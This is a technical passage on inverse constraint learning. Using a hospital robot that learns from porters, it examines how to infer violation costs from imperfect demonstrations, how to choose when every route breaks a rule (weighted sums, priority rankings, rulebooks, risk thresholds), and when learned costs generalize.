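A porter may cross the ward deliberately because of a mistaken belief. Suppose the porter believes with probability $p$ that the patients have been moved. The expected violation cost of crossing is then $(1-p)\,w$, so if the porter crosses to save 6 steps, we can infer only that $(1-p)\,w \le 6$. If the porter was 90% sure that the ward was empty, $w$ could be as high as 60. We would infer an upper limit of 6 if we assumed the porter knew the patients were still there.

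*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. Its simulated people make noisy choices based on their beliefs, and they discount a reward $d$ steps away by a factor of $1/(1+kd)$, so a small reward nearby can lead them to abandon a plan that looked better from a distance. The program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discount rates, given the observed path.

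In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but turns off into a donut shop on the way. Her path isn't the best way to reach either place, but it makes sense if she prefers the café and gives in to temptation when she gets near the donuts. Beth has the same preferences but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In another example, somebody eats donuts on two occasions out of three, and a model that includes temptation still gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. In a model without temptation, the best explanation is that they prefer donuts and the third occasion was noise. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain paths like Alice's and Beth's, explanations involving temptation got the highest ratings.

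Porters could behave like Alice, setting out on the clear route and then cutting through the ward when they reach its door. We would have to decide whether the robot should learn from the plan or from the shortcut, and we couldn't use statistics to decide.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly estimates an expert's reward together with the expert's possibly wrong beliefs about how the environment works. Beliefs are easier to identify if we already know the reward, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Its example is a server in a match who earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. For the porter, we know the step cost but not the violation cost, so we can estimate only the product of $1-p$ and $w$, as with $\beta$ and the difference in value. Comparing trips with an "occupied" sign on the door to trips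 with no sign would help to separate the two.

### Signs of intent

We can often tell whether somebody meant to break a rule by watching how they do it:

| | Deliberate breach | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | rises with the saving | about the same whatever the saving |
| Similar situations | the porter does it again | no pattern, unless a false belief persists |
| Beforehand | the porter turns towards the shortcut early | no preparation |
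| During the breach | the porter keeps it as small as possible | the size is accidental |
| Afterwards | the porter carries on to the far side | the porter turns back at once |
| Circumstances | attentive and well informed | distracted, hurried or misinformed |

Published methods use some of these signs. Every noisy-choice model uses the size of the saving, because it predicts a higher crossing rate when the saving is larger. Zheng and colleagues use repetition, treating an action that fits the usual pattern as reliable. Evans and colleagues use the path leading up to a decision to distinguish Alice from somebody who wanted donuts all along. They also model false beliefs.

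The evidence about attention comes from a different task, in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Xing analysed their 31,854 decisions. People's choices revealed almost nothing about how large the difference was (0.0001 bits per decision), while their response times revealed more (0.035 bits). They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. So a porter who hesitates at the ward door is probably weighing two options that seem nearly equal. A porter who rolls straight through either finds the choice easy or hasn't noticed the ward, and we can't tell which from speed alone. However, the task didn't involve breaking a rule, so the results may not apply to the porter.

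The remaining signs are plausible, but none of the methods described here treats them as evidence of intent. If each cell carries a penalty, a deliberate crossing should be short. But a mistake the porter corrects at once is also short, and a model that only counts cells can't distinguish the two. The direction in which the robot leaves the ward would be a better clue.

### Why behaviour and simplicity aren't enough

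All of these methods assume something about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A learner sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the learner knows this policy perfectly.

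Even then, every reward function $R$ fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$. Whatever the learner does, there is some reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the learner's regret is at least half the worst possible.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and argue as follows:

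1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself.
2. Given $\pi$, a few more lines of code are enough to construct some absurd pairs.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

In one absurd pair, the porter wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, the porter wants only to do whatever they are doing at each moment. In a third, the porter wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks what they want least.

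The sensible explanation also has a mirror image, $(-p, -R)$, with about the same complexity. In this version, the porter wants to wet the robot's wheels and wake the patients, but their planning is reversed, so they always do the opposite. Both explanations predict the same log, but they lead to different routes after the burst pipe. With costs of 5 for a wet cell and 12 for a quiet one, the robot crosses the water under the sensible reward, at 11 steps against 20, but goes past the patients under the mirror-image reward.

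The argument has two weaknesses. First, it depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since we could invent one in which the sensible pair is the shortest program of all. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They reason that a sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The mirror image doesn't depend on this conjecture, though, and it is the more dangerous of the two problems for a robot that has to act.

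Further observation doesn't help, because if two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains. This is harmless in physics, where either theory will do for making predictions. But the robot will act on the porter's preferences, so it matters which theory it uses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem in economics, where a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability always fits perfectly. The paper suggests experiments that change the person's environment. Those can help if we know how the person plans, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we don't.

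Only part of this applies to violation costs, because inverse constraint learning takes the nominal reward as given, which is already a strong assumption about what the porter wants. If every step costs 1, a porter who plans perversely should take very long routes. The log contains 10-step trips, so this porter plans sensibly about steps. We still can't rule out a porter who plans sensibly about steps and perversely about patients, unless we assume that the same planner handles both. We rely on that assumption when we estimate $\beta$ on routes that break no rules and then use it where rules are at stake.

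Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption* and don't see their result as a reason for despair. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share normative assumptions, which a learner could also use.

One option is to learn what people want from situations where a particular bias has little influence, then measure the bias elsewhere. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* does this for a roundabout. The method first learns what drivers value from trajectories that involve no decision to yield or pass. It then holds those values fixed and fits two bias parameters to drivers' decisions to yield or pass. One parameter describes how people misjudge probabilities. The fitted model predicted decisions about as well as a neural network, with much less training data. The method assumes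 that drivers value the same things in both situations, which is another normative assumption.

### Asking about the mistakes

We could also ask the porter which crossings were mistakes. Suppose 5 trips in 100 crossed the ward to save 6 steps. At $\beta = 1$, the estimated cost of crossing is $6 + \ln(95/5) = 8.9$ steps. If the porter says that four of the five were wrong turns, we can drop those four, and the estimate rises to $6 + \ln 95 = 10.6$ steps.

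A trip that the porter calls a mistake is also useful evidence. If the porter would rather have walked the 6 extra steps, the cost is at least 6, whereas the trip alone suggested it was at most 6. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson published a method for learning from failed demonstrations in 2016, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that failures can narrow down the rewards that fit. But porters may call a deliberate shortcut a slip once a nurse has complained. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's assessments of their own rationality change with how the issue is presented.

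Kim and colleagues' method needs less information. For each demonstrator, someone specifies an upper limit $\epsilon$ on how far the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, and doesn't need to identify which actions were mistakes.

Suppose the porter's trips are, on average, at most half a step worse than the best policy. If the cost $w$ is above 6, each crossing wastes $w - 6$ steps, and the porter crosses on one trip in twenty, so $(w-6)/20 \le 0.5$ and $w$ is at most 16. If $w$ is below 6, the porter wastes $6 - w$ steps on each of the other nineteen trips, so $w$ is at least 5.5. Now add trips where crossing saves 11 steps. If the porter crosses on 88% of them, the range narrows to between 6.8 and 11.6. If the porter still crosses on only one in twenty, it narrows to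 between 10.5 and 16.

Kim and colleagues prove that the set of rewards never grows as demonstrators are added, and that it can come close to the right set even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided their strengths cover enough of the task. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden portals, where each demonstrator knew only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy falls short under the learned reward, where 0 is perfect. Going from one demonstrator to twenty reduced the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy learner barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it favors whatever most demonstrators do, and nearly all of them did the wrong thing at every portal.

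They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy learner averaged 32% across the different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

In both experiments the demonstrators were ignorant rather than careless, and none was breaking a rule. Applying the method to violation costs raises a further problem, because the limit $\epsilon$ has to include the harm done by the mistakes. If a quiet cell really costs 100 steps and the porter slips into the ward once in twenty trips, those slips waste 4.7 steps per trip on average. The declared limit of half a step is then too low, and the conclusion that the cost is at most 16 is false. To declare a correct limit,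 we would need to know roughly how bad the breach is, which is what we were trying to learn. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results.

### When several porters share a rule

Differences between people can look like mistakes too. Suppose one porter in twenty doesn't mind crossing the ward and always does, while the other nineteen never do. The crossing rate in the combined log is then 5% whether the shortcut saves 6 steps or 11, which is what a constant slip rate would produce. If the log records who was steering, this is easy to fix by analysing each porter's trips separately.

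When it doesn't, the learner has to sort the trips itself. Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), by Shah and colleagues, does this while looking for constraints that everybody respects. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error in the constraints it inferred was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that assume a single known reward.

The sorting seems to have contributed little to that improvement. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times with two types of demonstrator, setting the number of types in the program to either one or two. The error was 0.0267 with the setting at one and 0.0233 at two, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs. Learning the demonstrators' preferences from the data, instead of taking them as given, probably mattered more. The user also has to specify the number of types in advance.

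Like Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, MOCI never bans a cell that appears in the log. If a porter crosses the quiet ward even once, on purpose or by accident, MOCI treats the ward as open to the robot.

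## How should an agent choose when every option breaks a constraint?

Suppose the burst pipe has closed the clear route and the water has spread. Option X crosses three wet cells, and option Y crosses one cell of the quiet ward. Both take the same number of steps. We treat as known the costs we got from the staff's answers, 5 steps for a wet cell and 12 for a quiet-ward cell.

### Where hard constraints and limits break down

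As before, hard constraints leave the robot with no permitted route and no defined probabilities. We might hope to recover an answer by treating each ban as a penalty that grows without limit. The odds are then

$$\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} = e^{\beta\,(w_{\text{quiet}} - 3\,w_{\text{wet}})}.$$

If both penalties go to infinity, these odds can approach zero, infinity or anything in between, depending on how fast each penalty grows, which a list of bans doesn't specify.

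Planning under limits fails more slowly when no policy can meet them. Suppose each rule allows an average of 0.25 cells per trip. A common way to plan under limits is to adjust the multipliers in rounds, raising each one by the amount by which the average exceeds its limit. With a step size of 1, the robot ends up taking X on 15% of trips, for an average of 0.45 wet cells and 0.85 quiet ones. The multipliers therefore rise by 0.2 and 0.6 per round, reach about 200 and 600 after 1,000 rounds, and keep rising.

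The ratio between the multipliers does settle at 3, but only because X crosses three wet cells. It would be 10 if X crossed ten, and it has nothing to do with patients or motors.

### Loosening the limits as little as possible

We could instead look for the smallest change that makes the limits achievable. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, find this change with an algorithm that alternates between improving the policy and moving it towards the limits. The algorithm keeps a running total $w_k$ of the disagreement between these two steps. Its multiplier is $(w_k - d_k)/\sigma$, where $d_k$ records how often the policy takes each action in each state and $\sigma$ is a fixed number. If no policy meets the limits, $w_k$ eventually changes by the same nonzero amount in every round, and since $d_k$ stays bounded, the multiplier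 grows without bound. That constant amount is the smallest shift of the constraints that would let some policy comply. For limits on averages, the policy converges to the best one under the shifted constraints.

"Smallest" depends on how we measure the shift. Grontas and colleagues measure it in visit frequencies, with a separate coordinate for each cell, so a shift spread over three wet cells counts as smaller than the same total shift on one quiet cell. By this measure, the hospital robot takes X on 25% of trips. If we instead minimize the squared changes to the two limits, it takes X on 15%. Neither method uses the violation costs. If the violation cost is 5 for each wet cell above the limit and 12 for each quiet cell, the robot takes X on one trip in twelve, which exactly reaches the wet-cell limit, and Y on the rest.

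The resulting policy can also be an odd compromise. Grontas and colleagues tested a 25-by-25 grid with 45 obstacles and limits on collisions and on the time the agent took to reach its goal. When they made the two limits incompatible, one resulting policy appeared to choose at random between heading for the goal along a path that wasn't safe enough and wandering around a safe part of the grid. Mixing the two keeps the average violation small, but a patient waiting for medicine would get little benefit from the trips on which the robot wanders.

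### Adding up the costs or ranking the rules

A weighted sum gives an answer directly. X costs $3 \times 5 = 15$ and Y costs 12, so the robot takes Y.

A priority ordering considers a lower-ranked rule only to break a tie on the higher ones. If the ward rule ranks above the wet-floor rule, X wins immediately, because it crosses no ward cells and Y crosses one. The number of wet cells doesn't matter:

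| Wet cells on X | Weighted sum | Ward rule ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X (5 against 12) | X |
| 2 | X (10 against 12) | X |
| 3 | Y (15 against 12) | X |
| 10 | Y (50 against 12) | X |

Many planners combine the two methods. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, rank classes of rules but add up weighted breaches within each class. For most rules, they measure a breach by how much of the trip they would have to delete for the rest to comply, then multiply that by the rule's weight. Their planner grows a tree of possible paths and keeps the path that violates the rules least, using travel time only to break ties.

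In their simulations, staying off the sidewalk ranked first and not crossing a solid center line second. The third class contained a rule against driving in the wrong direction, with a weight of 1, and a rule against crossing a dotted line, with a weight of 10. One test had two obstacles in the car's lane. Without the dotted-line rule, the car returned to its lane between the obstacles. With the rule, it stayed on the wrong side until it had passed both, because staying out scored 84.1, lower than the 87.4 for weaving back. This trade-off between two rules in the same class would not have been possible under a strict ranking of all the rules.

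The planner also ran on a real golf cart on a university campus in Singapore, at about 10 kilometers per hour. The cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car, then returned to its own lane, even though cutting through the oncoming lane would have been shorter. In another simulation, the planner switched to a much longer route to cut a third-class violation from 28.3 to 1.6. Because time ranked below every rule, it would have taken a detour of any length.

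### Rulebooks

Priority orderings force us to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues introduced *rulebooks* in 2019 to avoid this. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives the formal version. A rule is a function $r$ that assigns each trajectory a number, with 0 for full compliance and larger numbers for worse breaches. One rule may rank above another, the two may have equal rank, or they may be incomparable. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

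$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-ranked } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

Doing worse on one rule is acceptable only if the option also does better on a more important one. X does worse than Y on the wet-floor rule but better on the ward rule, which is acceptable if the ward rule ranks higher. If neither rule ranks above the other and the options differ on no other rule, then neither option is at least as good as the other, and the rulebook does not determine which to choose.

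Wongpiromsarn writes that weighted sums correspond to rules of equal rank. To get a weighted sum, we first have to merge the two rules into one, because the definition above contains no weights and so can't choose between X and Y when the rules are equal. The merged rule's violation score is 5 times the number of wet cells plus 12 times the number of quiet ones. A rulebook with only this rule is a weighted sum, while a rulebook that ranks every rule is a priority ordering. Helou et al. and Chang et al. tested rankings of this kind against people's judgments of driving and found agreement of around 80%.

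### Relaxing the rules from the bottom up

A controller can also begin with every rule in force and give up the least important ones first. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, sort rules into ranked classes and proceed as follows:

1. Look for a trajectory that obeys every rule.
2. If there is none, relax the lowest class, making its violations as small as possible, and keep enforcing the rest.
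3. If that fails, relax only the second-lowest class, then the lowest two together.
4. Continue upwards through the combinations until some trajectory is possible.

With the wet-floor rule in the lowest class and the ward rule above it, the robot finds X at step 2 and stops. With $N$ classes, it tries up to $2^N$ combinations.

The order of these steps has a flaw. Suppose only two routes remain, one crossing two ward cells and the other crossing one ward cell and one wet cell. Both enter the ward, so relaxing the wet-floor rule alone permits neither. The controller then relaxes the ward rule alone. Because it still enforces the wet-floor rule, it takes the route with two ward cells, even though the ranking that Xiao and colleagues define favors the other route. Relaxing the lower class along with the higher one, and minimizing breaches of the higher class first, would fix this.

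### Can large weights imitate a ranking?

If X never crosses more than 50 wet cells, a ward cost above 250 steps reproduces the ranking exactly. This works because cells come in whole numbers. If breaches vary continuously, as with the distance to a patient's bed, no finite weight is large enough, because any breach of the higher rule, however small, would have to outweigh every possible breach of the lower one.

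No single score can represent a ranking of two continuous rules. Each level of the higher rule would need its own interval of scores to hold all the levels of the lower rule, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction. This is impossible because fractions can be counted off one by one, but a continuous rule has too many levels to be counted that way.

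*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by changing the weights during the calculation. The planner starts with a weighted sum and gradually shrinks the weights on the lower rules towards zero, so the ranking of the rules eventually decides between any two fixed options. The older approach optimizes the top rule alone, then the second without making the first worse, and so on. This can leave the planner stuck, because it commits to a solution before considering the lower rules.

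The new and older methods were compared in simulated traffic. In one situation, a vehicle cuts in and joins a traffic jam ahead, while another vehicle occupies the car's destination, so the car can't avoid breaking its arrival rule. It can wait, which makes the arrival violation worse, or change lanes, which breaks the lowest-ranked rule. Changing lanes is better under the ranking. With the new method, the car changed lanes in 14 of 15 variants, and the overall result was better in 13. With the older method, it waited every time. However, the new method's average violation of the top rule, on collisions and clearance, was 0.0038, compared with 0.00006 for the older one, so ranking the methods by their average violations would put the older one first.

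### Which method does the porter use?

We can tell the two methods apart by varying the number of wet cells. A porter with costs of 5 and 12 starts to prefer Y to X when there are three wet cells. At $\beta = 0.5$, this porter takes Y 82% of the time with three wet cells and almost always with ten. A porter who ranks the ward first keeps choosing X, apart from slips, so a few trips with ten wet cells should be enough to distinguish the two.

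A switch is good evidence against the ranking, but the ranking may still be wrong if the porter doesn't switch. A porter who still chooses X at ten wet cells may put the cost of a quiet cell above 50 steps, or may think ten wet cells are hardly worse than one because the wheels are already wet. To test that possibility, we can shrink the ward breach instead. If the porter crosses ten wet cells to avoid touching the edge of the ward for a second, a ranking becomes much more plausible.

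Trades against delay can also show whether a person ranks one rule strictly above another. Suppose the violation cost is 5 steps for each wet cell crossed and 12 for waking a patient. This person would wake a patient rather than walk 13 extra steps, and would walk 13 extra steps rather than cross three wet cells. To be consistent, they must also prefer waking the patient to crossing three wet cells. But if they ranked the rule against waking patients above the rule against crossing wet cells, they would cross the wet cells. So a person can't be ranking one rule above the other if they would walk some extra steps, but only a finite number, to avoid breaking each rule, and harm from breaking the lower rule keeps adding up.

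This means the staff's answers support using weights, but only if the overall pattern reflects each person's preferences. The even split between one quiet cell and 12 extra steps could also occur if half the staff refused to enter the ward no matter how many extra steps it took to avoid it, and the other half hardly minded entering. We would need several answers from each person to distinguish the two cases.

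### When the outcome is uncertain

Strict rankings handle small risks poorly. Almost every trip carries some chance of waking a patient, and a robot that ranks not waking patients first would cross any amount of water to lower that chance from one in a million to one in two million.

Wongpiromsarn adds a risk measure $\rho$ and an acceptable level $\gamma$ to each rule. The violation then becomes

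$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\},$$

where $r_\tau$ is the uncertain size of the breach if the agent follows trajectory $\tau$. The risk measure might be the average breach, the worst possible breach, or the average over the worst few percent of cases. Any risk below $\gamma$ counts as full compliance, so lower-ranked rules can affect the choice.

In the worked example, a car travels at 15 meters per second towards pedestrians on a sidewalk. Whatever the car does, there is a 0.1% chance that one steps into the road. Slowing at all adds a 0.9% chance that one crosses, thinking the car is giving way, and braking hard adds a further 1%. Avoiding pedestrians ranks first and keeping to the lane second. Not holding up traffic and passenger comfort come below these and are not ranked against each other. The severity of a collision is the square of the speed at impact.

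| Action | Chance of collision | Severity | Other breach | Best choice if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | none | a 0.1% chance is acceptable |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | slight delay to traffic | only the worst case counts, and 175 is acceptable but 225 is not |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | none | traffic and comfort | no chance is acceptable, and the car must keep to its lane |
| Move over by 1 meter | 0 | none | lane position | no chance is acceptable, but 1 meter out of position is |

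Slowing gently raises the average severity from 0.225 to 1.75 because it encourages people to cross. Even with the ranking of the rules fixed, every action is best under some choice of risk measure and thresholds. The decision therefore depends mostly on the risk measure and thresholds, which somebody has to choose.

Wongpiromsarn (2026) turns this into a planner in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* and tests it on a simulated highway merge. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, avoid forcing the driver behind to brake, keep a three-second gap, and keep the ride comfortable. For the first three, the risk is the average over the worst 5% or 10% of 200 simulated reactions by other drivers. The starting plan exceeded the acceptable levels by (0, 0.28, 0, 0.6). Within 22 milliseconds, not counting the simulations, the planner had reduced this to (0, 0,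 0, 0.40), so only comfort still exceeded its acceptable level. This result also depends partly on the thresholds, which let the plan fall short of the three-second gap by up to 2 seconds in those worst cases, so a one-second gap could count as compliance.

### A model of deliberation

People don't necessarily add up costs or go down a ranking. In their 2021 paper, Glazier and colleagues borrow a psychological model, *multi-alternative decision field theory*, in which a person's attention moves back and forth between considerations. They start with two policies, one that knows only the task and one that also knows the learned penalties. In each state, the model works like this:

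1. Pick one of the two policies at random, with fixed probabilities, and attend only to that one.
2. Score each action by how much more likely that policy is to choose it than the average alternative.
3. Add the score to the action's running total. Earlier totals fade a little, and similar actions hold each other back.
4. Repeat, then take the action with the highest total.

This can reproduce people's tendency to compromise by picking the middle option, which simple averaging can't. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constraint policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two policies gives the middle action 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between the other two, so one of them is always at least as likely as the middle action.

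On 100 random grids, the deliberating agent took shorter paths, broke fewer constraints and collected smaller penalties than an agent that averaged the two policies. Part of this advantage may come from acting less randomly, since the averaging agent draws a random action at every step, while the deliberating agent samples many times before it acts. The experiment didn't force the agent to break a constraint, and it doesn't show that the trade-offs are human-like, because the demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy.

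Another drawback of the model, for a robot that already knows the costs, is that it counts the task reward twice. The constraint policy already weighs penalties against that reward, and the task policy adds it again. Suppose X is 2 steps shorter than Y, but Y is better overall by 1 step. At $\beta = 1$, the constraint policy chooses Y 73% of the time, while the task policy chooses X 88% of the time. If the robot attends equally to both, it usually chooses X and crosses the water. The model may therefore be useful for predicting what a porter will do, but it's a poor way for a robot to act on the porter's values.

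### Should every breach have a price?

The argument for ranking constraints by priority is that some breaches are too serious to commit just to avoid lesser ones, however many. Penlington and colleagues describe avoiding a collision as incomparably more important than obeying a traffic rule. With numerical penalties, avoiding enough small breaches always justifies a grave one. If the penalty for entering an operating theatre during surgery is 500 steps, a robot facing 101 wet cells goes through the theatre, and raising the penalty only raises the number of wet cells needed to make it do so. A ranking also requires less information, since nobody has to estimate how much worse it is to break one rule than another, and it gives a reason for each choice that a regulator can check.

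The argument for weighting constraints instead of ranking them is that a ranking ignores how large each violation is. A robot that ranks not waking patients first would cross a thousand wet cells to avoid waking one patient, even if this ruined its motors and nobody got their medicine. People also object to strict rankings in milder cases, as when every annotator preferred the car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. Thresholds soften the problem, but they treat nearly equal risks very differently. If the acceptable chance of waking a patient is 1%, a 0.9% chance carries no penalty, but the robot must avoid a 1.1% chance however much water it has to cross, as long as some option meets the threshold.

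Weights are the better default for rules that people visibly trade against each other, with ranking reserved for a few boundaries between classes of rules. Demonstrations can supply the weights, because a trade shows how much weight a person gives a rule, but they can't establish a boundary, because a porter who never makes a trade may just give the rule a very high weight. Somebody responsible for the robot has to decide where the boundaries go, preferably after asking the people who would be harmed. The hospital might put the operating theatres in a class above wet floors and sleeping patients, which would keep their weights of 5 and 12 steps. The robot would then take Y, and the route through the theatres would stay closed however far the water spread.

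## Do learned costs carry over to conflicts the demonstrators never faced?

Learned costs can carry over to a new conflict, but only under assumptions that the original demonstrations can't confirm. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write that inferred constraints can generalize effectively across multiple environments, but Qadri and colleagues warn that constraints learned on one robot don't easily transfer to a robot that moves differently. Both mainly consider environments where the agent can still satisfy the constraints. Once the hospital robot's clear route has closed, every remaining option breaches a constraint, so its learned costs must also rank those breaches correctly.

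### Features missing from the data

Suppose the porter's log covers only afternoon deliveries, when most patients are awake and crossing a quiet cell costs 3 steps. The pipe bursts at three in the morning, when crossing costs 30. If the learner has no feature for the time of day, the robot uses the afternoon cost and goes through the ward to avoid one wet cell. The learned costs may fit the log perfectly, and more afternoon trips wouldn't reveal the problem. Adding the time as a feature wouldn't help unless the log also included night trips.

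*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns rules for choosing between a self-driving car's candidate plans. It can learn exceptions, such as speeding briefly to overtake safely, and thresholds, such as a safe time to collision. But people have to write the predicates, which are the basic conditions the rules can refer to. If the right choice depends on who caused a narrow gap, as it seemed to in one of the driving studies, someone has to supply a predicate for that.

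A feature can also be too specific, like the earlier one for "cell 17", which no longer helped once the puddle had moved.

### When costs don't add up

Penalty learning usually relies on the assumption that a trip's cost is the sum of the costs of its violations. For example, if the cost is 5 steps for a wet cell and 12 for a quiet one, a route through a wet cell and then a quiet cell has a total cost of 17, while a route through two quiet cells has a total cost of 24. If these are the only routes left and they are equally long, the robot takes the first.

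But a robot with wet wheels leaves a slippery trail in the ward, where patients get up at night. If the two breaches together do 30 steps' worth of harm, the robot should have taken the second route. No trip in the log broke both rules, so the log contains no evidence of this combined harm. The sum can also overstate the harm, as when the robot drives through a second puddle with wheels that are already wet.

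Published methods don't all add costs. In FLoRA, when several rules are joined by "and", the plan's score is roughly its score on the worst rule. A rule that must hold throughout a trip likewise gets its score from the worst moment. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a trajectory cost of

$$c(\tau) = 1 - \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}\phi(s,a),$$

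where $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that an action is safe. One clearly unsafe action brings this cost close to 1, and further breaches can hardly raise it.

These ways of combining breaches can lead to different decisions. In the earlier choice between X, with three wet cells, and Y, with one quiet cell, adding the costs favored Y. Judging each trip by its worst breach favors X, at 5 against 12. The product formula barely distinguishes them, giving X a cost of 0.9999 and Y a cost of 0.99 when the safety probabilities are 0.05 for a wet cell and 0.01 for a quiet one. All three methods give a fully compliant trip the best possible score, so we can't tell from compliant trips which method matches the porter's values.

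I found no experiment that tests additivity for learned violation costs. Glazier and colleagues define the agent's goal as minimizing the sum of the penalties, and they assume this in their experiments. We could test additivity by asking staff about trips that break two rules at once. Ten rules form 45 pairs, so testing pairs is feasible, but testing larger combinations soon becomes impractical.

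### Harm or a local price

A learned cost carries over to new conflicts only if it measures how bad the breach is. Multipliers don't measure this, because they change with the length of the detour needed to avoid the breach. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) divides the demonstrator's overall reward into a task reward and a residual, then reuses the residual as a constraint when the robot handles new objects. The residual can still steer the robot away from bad behaviour, but it is a negative reward scaled by a multiplier, so its size may reflect the original task as well as the harm.

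Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour give a small example of this confusion in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses between two actions, and the second is worth 2 more than the first. With $\beta = 1$, the agent would choose the second action 88% of the time, but a limit holds this to 75%. A learner that doesn't account for the limit infers that the second action is worth only $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, more than the first. If the limit is then removed, the learner still predicts 75%, but the agent chooses the second action 88% of the time. The difference between 2 and 1.1 is the limit's multiplier, which the learner has wrongly included in the reward.

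### When does a learned reward generalize?

In their main theorem, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to produce the right behaviour under every limit, and in every environment slightly different from the original, only if it equals the true reward apart from a constant. This holds however small the allowed changes to the environment are.

We can see why by listing the ways to change a reward without changing the behaviour it produces. With entropy regularization, the form of noisy choice that applies to one action at a time, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for exactly the rewards

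$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s) \;+\; \big[\eta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,\eta(s')\big] \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(s,a), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The last term represents the ambiguity from the two-action example. If a constraint is already at its limit, making the breach more rewarding doesn't change the agent's behavior, because it can't breach the constraint any more often. The sum includes only constraints that are at their limits.

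The middle term is called *potential shaping*, where $\eta$ can be any function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. Suppose a learner overestimates the cost of entering the lift lobby by 3 steps and underestimates the cost of leaving it by 3 steps. These errors cancel on every trip through the lobby. Builders then move a door so that it opens into the corridor beyond the lobby. The learned reward still includes the extra 3-step cost for going through the door, but the robot no longer leaves the lobby afterwards, so nothing cancels the error. If this route is 2 steps shorter than the alternative, the robot wrongly takes the alternative.

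To state the theorem precisely, let $P_0$ be the original transition probabilities. Learning *generalizes* to a set of new environments if all the rewards that fit the demonstrations produce the same optimal behaviour in each of them. Under the theorem's assumptions, which entropy regularization satisfies if the original limits are achievable and the learner's class of rewards contains the true one, learning generalizes to a neighbourhood of $P_0$ and to all constraint limits if and only if every reward that fits has the form $r_{\text{true}} + \text{constant}$. (The constant is harmless in their setting because runs never end. On hospital trips of different lengths, an extra charge per step would change how much a delay matters.)

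If the learner can assign any reward to any action in any state, and there is more than one state, the condition always fails. Restricting the rewards to a few features can rescue it. Let the columns of $\Phi$ be the learner's features, and let $\Xi$ contain the potential-shaping terms and the known constraint costs. The demonstrations identify the true reward exactly if

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi, \Xi] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi + \operatorname{rank}\Xi.$$

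No combination of features may match potential shaping or the cost of a known constraint. A learner estimating a penalty for wet cells fails this test if the hospital has a known limit on wet cells, because the penalty's feature and the limit's cost are identical.

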